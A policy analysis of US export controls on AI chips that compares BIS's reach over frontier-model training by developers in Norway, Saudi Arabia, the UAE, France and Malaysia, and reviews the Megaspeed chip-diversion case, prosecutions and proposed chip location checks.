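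The rules on remote use are the same in Saudi Arabia as in Norway, but the rules on people are slightly stricter because Saudi Arabia is in Country Group D:4, the list based on missile concerns. Global Sanctions' *US eases UAE export controls* (2026) explains that BIS lifted the missile-related limits in sections 744.3 and 744.6 for the UAE when it took the country off that list. These limits still apply in Saudi Arabia, so an American engineer who moved from a chatbot to a missile project there would need a licence. They don't affect ordinary commercial training.

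No rule restricts the model weights, although a term in the chip licence could. BIS would know how many chips had arrived, where they were and probably who was using them. It would learn the size of the run or the results of safety tests only if it had asked for them in the licence.

The July 2026 exemption for the UAE frees eight named US firms from all of this. OpenAI's legal position in Abu Dhabi is now closer to its position in Norway than to its position in Saudi Arabia. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) calls the arrangement "entity-specific", and an American developer that isn't on the list is in much the same position in the UAE as in Saudi Arabia.

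### A Saudi or Emirati developer at home

Humain needs a licence for its chips, and the one it received in 2025 covers more than enough for this training run. G42 needs no licence until 6 April 2027, or later if BIS extends the exemption. BIS has not approved MGX, an Emirati company that invests in AI, by name, but it reviews applications involving MGX favourably, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*.

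Steptoe also points out that approval doesn't override the end-use controls in Part 744. Section 744.24 is in that part, so if G42 rented 1,000 H200s to a Chinese developer, it would need a licence, just as a Norwegian cloud company would. G42 needs no licence for chips used for its own work or for customers that BIS has no concerns about.

Neither company is a US person, though their American employees are. The EAR let both companies do what they like with the finished weights. The Saudi company in the earlier example could now copy its model to London or give it to a partner in Riyadh. The diffusion rule would have required a licence for either. Humain's chip licence might restrict what it does with its weights, but no licence restricts what G42 does with a model trained on exempt chips.

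BIS may still know more about G42's cluster than about an American one in Norway. G42 says it will run its chips in a "Regulated Technology Environment", a compliance framework approved under BIS guidelines. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports that the US promised the UAE continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance". G42 and its American partners were also exploring a "common operating picture", which normally means a live view of a situation shared by several parties. US officials could learn a lot from it about where the chips are and who logs in. But the public descriptions are all about security, and none mentions telling anyone that a model had failed a safety test.

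### A European developer in Europe

Suppose a French lab trains the model near Paris. It needs no licence for the chips, its engineers need none to use them, and its American employees face only the narrow limits in section 744.6. The weights were never in the United States, and their only connection to American export law is through the chips that produced them, a connection that no longer counts. Under the present rules, BIS could not forbid any of this and would learn very little about it.

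The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires a developer that wants to sell a general-purpose model in the EU to notify the European Commission within two weeks if its training passes 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

The lab would face restrictions under American law only if it resold its chips or moved them, for example to its own site in Malaysia.

### A Chinese developer renting in Malaysia

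This is the developer that BIS had in mind, and it is subject to the most US law. A Malaysian operator faces two licence requirements, one based on the destination and one based on the customer. An American cloud company in Johor faces only the customer requirement. BIS reviews applications under that requirement case by case, but approval for a cluster this size would be surprising. The operator's American engineers face only the narrow limits in section 744.6.

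If the cluster is already running, the operator has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or risk its future supply of chips. Malaysia seems willing to cooperate. Its government told data centres to follow the American rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The country has attracted nearly $100 billion of investment in data centres since 2021, so it has a lot to lose from a dispute over chips.

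BIS has much less control over what comes out of the data centre. The Chinese developer can now send the finished weights to Shenzhen without breaking any rule on weights. If BIS approved the rental, it could require the operator to keep the weights where they were, but the operator would then be making promises about customer files it may not be able to see.

A licence application would give BIS the customer's name and the number of chips. If the operator never applied, BIS would depend on tips, the company's public statements or Malaysian officials. It would probably never hear about a developer that split its rentals among small, unconnected sites.

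### A Chinese developer on Chinese chips

The same developer might instead rent Huawei Ascend chips in Malaysia. If BIS is right about how Huawei's suppliers made these chips, General Prohibition 10 forbids using them, and section 744.24 would cover them as well. In practice, BIS can't set conditions, because the companies involved have no reason to apply for a licence.

An American who installed, serviced or financed the chips would be the easiest person to punish, because a US court could reach them. The US could put pressure on the data centre only through its bank or its other chip suppliers, and could do little to the Chinese developer.

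Nothing restricts the weights, and BIS would receive no shipping records or customer reports. It would find out about the cluster from intelligence agencies, journalists or satellite photographs.

### The six cases together

American staff face much the same narrow limits in every case, unless they work with Huawei's chips. No rule in force directly controls the model weights in any case. The table shows how the cases differ.

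| Developer and place | What BIS can forbid today | What it can demand in a licence | What it would learn | What it would probably never hear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US developer in Norway | Nothing | Nothing | Shipment records, if the chips leave from the US | The run, the test results, where the weights are |
| US developer in Saudi Arabia | The chips | Security, reports, limits on users, perhaps safety tests | Number and location of chips, probably the users | The run and the test results, unless the licence asks |
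| Humain in Saudi Arabia | The chips | The same | The same | The same |
| G42 in the UAE | Large rentals to Chinese customers | Nothing for exempt chips | Probably a good deal about chip security | The run and the test results |
| French developer in France | Nothing | Nothing | Almost nothing | Almost everything |
| Chinese developer renting in Malaysia | The chips for the data centre | Customer checks, limits on use, limits on passing on weights | Customer's name and chip count, if the operator applies | Small rentals, where the weights go |
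| Chinese developer on Huawei chips in Malaysia | Use of the chips, if they are subject to the EAR | Nothing in practice | Whatever spies and journalists find | Most of the rest |

### Can the finished weights stay abroad?

Storing model weights on a server in Oslo isn't an export, a reexport or a transfer, so no export rule can require the US developer to move them to the United States. BIS could control sending them elsewhere, but it has had no rule that does so for general-purpose models since it dropped the 4E091 classification.

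The Norwegian copy may not be subject to the EAR. A copy in California is, because everything physically in the United States is. For a copy that has never been there, BIS used to rely on section 734.9(l), which covered weights trained on US-controlled chips. Without that provision, BIS would have to argue that the model is of US origin because the engineers and the code were in California. That argument has some merit, but the origin rules suit machines better than a model that people in one country train on computers in another.

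Even if BIS won that argument, the weights would probably still count as EAR99, and EAR99 items can go to most countries without a licence. The exceptions are embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea, recipients on the Entity List, and uses connected with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A model built specially for a controlled purpose, such as designing missiles, might also fall under an existing classification. Otherwise, an American lab could apparently send its best closed model to an unlisted private company in Shenzhen without a licence. The lab has strong commercial reasons not to, and the position was the same before January 2025, but the gap is strange when the chips that run the model can need a licence.

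Customers can also use the model from abroad without receiving a copy of it. In 2014, BIS took the view that letting customers use software online isn't an export, and that view should also cover a model on a server in Oslo.

BIS could close the gap fairly quickly by restoring the classification through an interim final rule. It could also tell a single company by letter that certain exports need a licence because of the risk of a prohibited use, as it did with Nvidia's H20 chips for China in April 2025. Such a letter would suit a planned transfer to a risky buyer much better than an American lab's own backup copy in Norway.

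BIS could also use a chip licence to restrict the weights, as the January 2026 rule on chip sales to China does for some buyers, but it has no licence in Norway to which it could add this condition.

### Would a zone under another country's law change the destination?

Some governments want to host data centres governed by another country's law, sometimes called "data embassies". Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, published in April 2025, would allow versions of this. An American developer might hope that chips sent to a zone in Riyadh under American law would count as staying in the United States, or at least as not going to Saudi Arabia.

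On the text of the EAR, the licence requirement does not appear to depend on which country's courts hear disputes about the data. For Country Group D:4, it depends on where the chips physically go. The other main test is where the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A licence officer would therefore treat 50,000 H200s bound for Riyadh as an export to Saudi Arabia.

Hong Kong has its own courts and a common law system quite unlike mainland China's, and for years BIS treated it as a separate destination. BIS stopped doing so in December 2020, and Morrison Foerster notes that "China" now includes Hong Kong for US export control purposes. BIS sets a destination's status under the EAR according to its own view of the risk, and that view had changed, though Hong Kong's private law did not change that month.

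BIS could treat a Saudi zone differently by listing it separately or by approving its operator by name, as it did with companies in the UAE. A zone that gave American inspectors clear rights of entry might also make a licence easier to get. But a developer that relied on the zone without a written answer from BIS would be taking a big risk. A zone under Chinese law in Malaysia wouldn't help a Chinese developer, because Malaysia would still be the destination and the headquarters test would still apply.

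### Control of access and oversight of training

In all six cases, BIS's powers cover who gets a lot of computing power and where. No rule limits the size of a permitted developer's training run, requires anyone to test the model, sets security standards for the weights or lets an official stop a run that is going badly. An American lab in Norway could follow every export rule while training a model that its own staff thought was dangerous.

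The Bureau of Industry and Security's remote access rule cites concerns about better weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, "algorithmic theft" and "weaponized disinformation", all things that a hostile country might do with a model. Export control has never been designed to deal with an accident at a friendly lab, or with a model that behaves in ways its developer didn't intend, though either would be just as serious if the lab had permission to own its chips.

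BIS makes its main decision before the chips arrive, when it can check the buyer but has no model to examine. The facts that matter for safety emerge during and after training, as the developer learns what the model can do. To oversee that stage, officials would need the right to ask questions at the time and staff who could understand the answers.

#### Could a licence impose safety duties?

The best objection is that BIS doesn't need a safety rule because it can put safety duties in chip licences, and the law hardly limits the conditions it can set there. For a 50,000-chip cluster in Riyadh, BIS could require 30 days' notice before any training run above 10²⁶ operations, independent tests of whether the model helps people make biological weapons, and a copy of the test results. The developer would have to accept these conditions to get the chips.

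Most of the elements have precedents. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tied chip exports to promises about models in its January 2026 rule on China and in the diffusion rule. The Commerce Department also tests frontier models under its voluntary agreements, so BIS could ask colleagues in its department to read the results.

The 2024 deal between Microsoft and G42 comes closest to imposing a safety duty. Microsoft (2024) described a binding agreement, developed in close consultation with both governments, that covered the "secure, trusted, and responsible development and deployment of AI". The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* says the deal sets binding standards on responsible AI, cybersecurity, export controls and data protection. This seems to be evidence that Washington can get more than chip counts when a foreign company wants American technology badly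 enough.

But the agreement is between two companies, and the public descriptions don't define "responsible" or specify who would test a model. Microsoft also mostly uses its Emirati chips to run existing models for customers. Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft unveils US$15.2bil AI investments in UAE* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the chips provide access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, open-source developers and Microsoft. Terms written for that business may include little about training a new frontier model. Microsoft also said that its chip licences required strong cybersecurity, national security "and other technology conditions". That last phrase could cover a safety test, though it would be odd for nobody to have mentioned one.

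The bigger weakness is that these safety duties apply only where a developer needs a licence. An American lab that didn't want an outside tester in Riyadh could build in Norway, or in Abu Dhabi if it was one of the eight exempt firms. It could also build in Texas, where no export licence is involved. A lab's safety duties would therefore depend on which data centre it used. That might be a sensible way to keep the most sensitive training in safer countries, but it's a poor way to make training safer.

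In theory, the threat to withhold later chips reaches further. Every advanced chip is subject to the EAR wherever it goes, and a frontier developer needs a new generation of chips every couple of years. BIS can therefore put pressure on a developer by making its next shipment difficult, without having to prove that it has authority over a training run.

An American lab in Norway, though, doesn't need a licence that BIS could refuse unless BIS first writes a new rule or adds a party to a restricted list. The lab could also have its next chips delivered to the United States, which isn't an export. Its existing cluster would keep working, and at 90 days a run, 50,000 H200s could train about 16 models of this size in four years. The threat of refusing a licence should work better on G42 or Humain, but neither is currently among the most advanced developers.

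BIS could still extend the method to everyone. Because it kept worldwide jurisdiction over advanced chips, it could use a single interim final rule to bring back a licence requirement for Norway and France, with safety conditions for any cluster above a certain size. The result would resemble the diffusion rule and draw the same complaints from allies and American companies, and BIS would still have no say over a lab that trained in the United States.

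## How well do the chip controls work in practice?

The controls have made it hard for Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's best chips openly, but they haven't kept those companies from training on them. Some Chinese developers have rented the chips in South-East Asia, which was mostly legal until November 2026. Smugglers have also taken chips into China without the required licence. Journalists often don't distinguish between the two, and the Megaspeed scandal involves allegations of both.

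### Chinese developers training abroad

In November 2025 the Financial Times named Alibaba and ByteDance among the Chinese companies training their latest language models in South-East Asian data centres. The practice had grown since April, when the US government restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. DeepSeek was an exception. It had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the controls tightened, so it could train in China.

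The Wall Street Journal has reported the number of chips in three cases. In early 2025, engineers from a Chinese company rented about 300 Nvidia servers in Malaysia to build AI models, or about 2,400 chips at the usual eight per server. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, in Jakarta. That cluster is at least six times the size at which an operator now needs a licence under section 744.24. ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia. Each has more than twice the TPP of an H200, so ByteDance would have had more computing power than the 50,000 H200s in the Abu Dhabi example.

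These reports are better evidence that offshore training happens than of how much there is. Until November 2026, most data centres didn't have to tell BIS who was renting their chips, so officials had no overall figure.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because CNAS had to rely on scattered evidence such as press investigations. A month later the Financial Times, using sales contracts and company filings, reported that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in three months. That is about 17,000 to 33,000 chips at $30,000 to $60,000 each. At that pace, the yearly total would be well within the CNAS range, though the newspaper's figure was a minimum.

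### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, put Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres and sold the computing power to Chinese customers. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), the Chinese businesswoman Alice Huang founded the company in 2023, Nvidia gave it a sought-after approval within four days, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia.

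#### The money

Reuters reviewed Megaspeed's internal records for 2024 and 2025 and found $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware that US rules keep out of China, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). The headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars. The total covers hardware contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). It therefore isn't the value of the chips Megaspeed received, and it may count some machines twice.

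The largest items in Megaspeed's records involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore unit. InternetUA's *Чипи Nvidia на $13,3 млрд для клієнтів із Китаю* (2026) describes one record of a $2.12 billion deposit for 615 computing systems and another of a $1.52 billion order for 440 Blackwell systems. Both amended an agreement under which the customer rents chips in overseas data centres. Stanciuc's *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'* (2026) reports that Megaspeed also recorded an $804 million order for GB300 systems from a supplier linked to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List.

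The two Apex records work out to about $3.45 million per system, roughly the price of a full rack of 72 Blackwell chips. If the systems were such racks and the records cover different machines, Apex was reserving about 76,000 chips with a combined TPP above 2.4 billion. That is three times the Abu Dhabi cluster and 200 times the new licensing threshold. But a deposit doesn't prove delivery, and the records don't show who used the computing power or prove that any hardware reached China.

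The Apex deals matter for the dispute over whether earlier rentals were legal. A customer that puts down a deposit on 615 particular systems looks more like their buyer than like a cloud customer, and chips destined for a company headquartered in China have needed a licence since 2023. But a refundable deposit is also a fairly normal way to reserve computing power that someone else owns and runs. Alibaba says Apex never violated American export controls.

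#### The diversion allegations

A separate and more serious allegation is that chips went to China. Bloomberg reported in late November that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. The Information reported in a headline that her ties to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, enabled more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China. According to ABC News, Singapore's government has confirmed that it investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia and may have gone on elsewhere.

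No court has found that Megaspeed diverted chips, and the company says its business is lawful. Singapore's police questioned Alice Huang and released her because they found no basis for prosecution, according to Prime Minister Lawrence Wong in AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). US officials suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence, but the attorney general said in November that the Justice Department had not reached a conclusion.

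#### The investigation

According to a joint statement from the Commerce and Justice departments, Commerce opened an inquiry in 2024 and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which was still open in late November 2026. The statement doesn't accuse Nvidia or any official of wrongdoing.

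BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection. In the meantime, Nvidia's refusal to sell was only company policy and did not bind other sellers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Commerce had been late to restrict sales. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, according to ABC News. If that is right, the delay was due more to trade policy than to a lack of evidence, and better detection would not have prevented it.

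The listing covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including Apex, and sets a presumption of denial for everything subject to the EAR. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in a diversion, but didn't claim that one had occurred.

BIS probably named the subsidiaries one by one because its affiliates rule is suspended. Even if that rule returns in January, it won't affect Alibaba, because restrictions on Apex don't extend to its parent.

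#### Nvidia's chief executive and Congress

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November over a personal matter. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reports that the board reinstated him on 23 November, the day after Trump last publicly called for it. Trump said the attorney general had confirmed that the government "does not possess evidence" of unlawful conduct by Huang. That statement doesn't clear the company, and Trump also asked Nvidia to continue its internal investigation of its compliance with export controls.

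House members questioned Huang under oath for nearly 12 hours on 1 December and later published a 253-page transcript, in which he said "I do not recall" 138 times, according to Ruwitch (2026), *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times*. He could not recall or didn't know, among other things, how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the company and why it had stopped selling to it, according to the majority's summary, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). The summary is hardly neutral, but readers can check it against the full transcript.

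Two days later Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, add that he maintained Nvidia had complied with the controls. In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Nvidia's chief executive and its critics now agree that diversion happens, but they still disagree about how much occurs and what Nvidia knew.

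House Democrats asked Lutnick to provide records by 1 December on whether anyone halted the Commerce investigation. The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

### Prosecutions and what prosecutors must prove

The Justice Department and BIS brought several large cases in 2025 and 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports a recent one against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, which would hold about 7,300 chips at eight per server.

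| Date | Who and what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Cadence, a US maker of chip design software, over sales to a Chinese military university | Guilty plea, more than $140 million in penalties |
| November 2025 | Four people in a Florida case over Nvidia chips | Charges |
| December 2025 | Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner, over exports and attempted exports of Nvidia chips worth at least $160 million | Guilty pleas |
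| February 2026 | Applied Materials, a US maker of chipmaking equipment, over shipments to the Chinese foundry SMIC | Settlement of about $252 million |
| March 2026 | Three people linked to the US server maker Super Micro, over servers worth about $2.5 billion, some of which prosecutors say went to China | Charges |
| November 2026 | A Chinese national, over 917 servers | Charges |

The two biggest penalties were against established American companies for selling software and equipment. The chip cases are mostly against individuals and small traders, and none in the table involves renting out computing power.

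The "knowledge" standard partly explains the pattern. Exporting a chip without a required licence is a civil violation even if the exporter did not mean to break the law, but for a crime prosecutors must show that the defendant acted wilfully. Before 19 November 2026, however, the destination did not trigger a licence requirement for a sale to a Singaporean company with a data centre in Malaysia. Such a sale was a violation, civil or criminal, only if the seller knew, in the EAR's broad sense, that the chips were really going to China or to a Chinese company.

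Huang's testimony shows how difficult it can be to establish what a seller knew. He said repeatedly that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, was responsible for export compliance and customer checks. The committee chairmen accused Huang of "willful blindness" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). That phrase is close to the EAR's own test for knowledge. But Huang's failure to remember in December 2026 doesn't show whether he knew in 2024, so a case against Nvidia would depend on its emails and customer files from the time. Any sale after the records request of May 2025 would have been much harder to defend, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month.

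The new licence requirement for the five named countries helps prosecutors. If a Singaporean company now receives advanced chips in Malaysia, prosecutors can establish the basic violation by showing only that there was no licence, without proving where the seller thought the chips would end up. This may be the most useful part of the November rule for enforcement, though it doesn't concern remote access.

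To add a company to the Entity List, officials need only reasonable cause to believe that it poses a significant risk to US interests. This lets them act quickly, but it also means that a company can lose its chip supply without proof that it did anything wrong.

#### Too few inspectors

BIS had only about a dozen export control officers posted abroad in 2025, and CNAS noted that a single officer covered all of South-East Asia and Australia. An officer can count the servers in one hall in a day or so, but one company, Megaspeed, had projects in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. An inspection also confirms where chips are only for the day of the visit.

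Host governments aren't much better placed to track chips. Malaysia, for example, has asked for the names of its own chip importers. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Two years into an investigation, this is the best prospect of a full count, which should be worrying because the lawyers work for the suspect.

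### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act would replace some of those inspections with technology. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version. Within 180 days of becoming law, it would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved or tampered with. On 4 December 2026 the two House chairmen were still urging Congress to pass export control legislation before the end of the year. If it doesn't, the bill will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January.

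The usual proposal is a version of the timing check that BIS suggested in the diffusion rule. A trusted server sends a chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a key that only it holds, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than 300 kilometres per millisecond, so

maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is no more than 750 kilometres away, so it could be in Johor but not in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore. Slow replies prove little, because a congested network also causes delays. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is where it should be, but it can't show where a missing one has gone. It would still help an officer who can visit only a few sites choose which ones to inspect.

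Nvidia objected strongly at first, arguing in an August 2025 blog post that chips should have no back doors or kill switches because any built-in control would help hackers and hostile governments. It also worried about losing foreign customers, who may not want chips that send information to the US government. China's internet regulator had just summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the H20, citing American proposals for location tracking.

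The security argument is strong against a kill switch, because an attacker could use one to shut down a hospital's or a bank's computers. It is much weaker against a location check that can't change what a chip does. Nvidia seems to have partly accepted this distinction. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had built location software that customers could choose to install. An optional check will catch few smugglers, but it makes it harder to argue that a mandatory one is technically impossible.

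Location checks would not stop companies from using rented chips remotely. The 36,000 Blackwell chips that ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia would all pass if they were in that country. BIS would need to know who was logging in, and only the data centre's operator could provide that information.

### Will the hold last?

BIS's influence over training abroad depends on foreign data centres wanting chips that are subject to US law, which they clearly do at the moment. Alibaba's unit was willing to commit billions of dollars to Nvidia systems in other countries, although Huawei sells AI chips in China. G42 and Humain accepted American security conditions to get the chips. The main alternatives to Nvidia's chips, from companies such as AMD and Google, are also American designs and subject to the same rules.

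Huawei has made little progress selling AI chips abroad. In May 2025, a week after BIS warned about using Huawei's Ascend chips, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project using 3,000 of them, and the government distanced itself from the announcement almost immediately. Supply was also a problem. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025 and that most or all would go to Chinese customers.

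An Ascend 910C has a TPP of about 12,000, so 200,000 of them would total 2.4 billion. By the estimate above, Apex, a Chinese company, reserved at least that much in its two deals with Megaspeed of Singapore. Those deals may therefore have matched a year of Huawei's output.

Chinese output is growing, however. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026, three times Kessler's upper estimate for all its AI chips in 2025. Those chips would total about 7 billion TPP, equal to nine Abu Dhabi clusters. But Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's total computing power would fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027, because Nvidia was growing faster. Even so, Huawei can make enough chips to supply a few large data centres in friendly countries. A government that wants independence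 from Washington may accept slower chips if it can get them.

Chips already abroad are a more immediate limit on the controls. Putting Megaspeed on the Entity List stops its next shipment and makes American parts and software harder to get, but the racks it already owns will run for years. A developer at the frontier soon needs newer chips, but one content to stay somewhat behind can use old ones for much longer.

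The US government is also loosening its own hold. It has approved more than 879,000 AI chips for China, according to a headline in EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). If all of them were H200s and were delivered, they would total nearly 14 billion TPP, almost six times the Apex estimate. Some approved chips may never be delivered, but a Chinese developer that can get licensed chips in Shenzhen has less reason to rent chips in Johor, and BIS has less leverage over it.

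The hold therefore looks strong for perhaps the next two or three years over anyone who wants a new frontier-sized cluster. It is already weak over developers who can make do with existing chips, and it will weaken further if Huawei meets its targets. BIS would do well to use it now to secure arrangements that will outlast the chips, such as inspection rights and agreements with host governments.

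### Reactions to the November 2026 rule

Malaysia has told its data centres to comply. Singapore has cooperated but has been more careful about whose law it is enforcing. Wong said his government was looking at whether Megaspeed had broken Singapore's laws, while the US pursued its own investigation. This limits the help BIS can expect, because a false customs declaration is an offence in Singapore but renting chips to a Chinese company generally isn't.

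The rule affects real projects in Thailand and Indonesia, because Megaspeed had plans in both and INF Tech's chips were to be in Jakarta. It is harder to explain from the Megaspeed case why Brazil is covered, since none of the seven companies that BIS listed is there. BIS has said only that all five countries carry a higher-than-normal risk of diversion.

BIS issued the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet President Xi. Beijing called the controls "economic coercion". That protest was fairly predictable, and it matters more whether China will respond with its own export controls, as it did in 2025.

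Companies have mostly objected to particular effects of the rule. Korean chip manufacturers fear losing small South-East Asian customers, and Alibaba is contesting Apex's listing. The exemption for recommender systems softens the rule for some Chinese companies, but EconoTimes reports that data centres must meet reporting and due-diligence conditions to use it. Nvidia is in a poor position to lobby against the rule because Congress is investigating its chief executive, Jensen Huang. He told the House that smuggling needed to be combated and that advanced chips needed strong licensing rules.

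American developers may face more risk from the president than from the rule. On 20 November Trump said that "we're not allowing data centers to go into other countries" because China would take them all, and promised "tremendous penalties" for companies that tried. He gave no details and said he hadn't briefed his officials. Taken literally, this would stop a US lab from building a data center in Norway, which BIS's rules allow without a licence. It would also contradict the exemption that BIS gave eight American companies in the UAE four months earlier.
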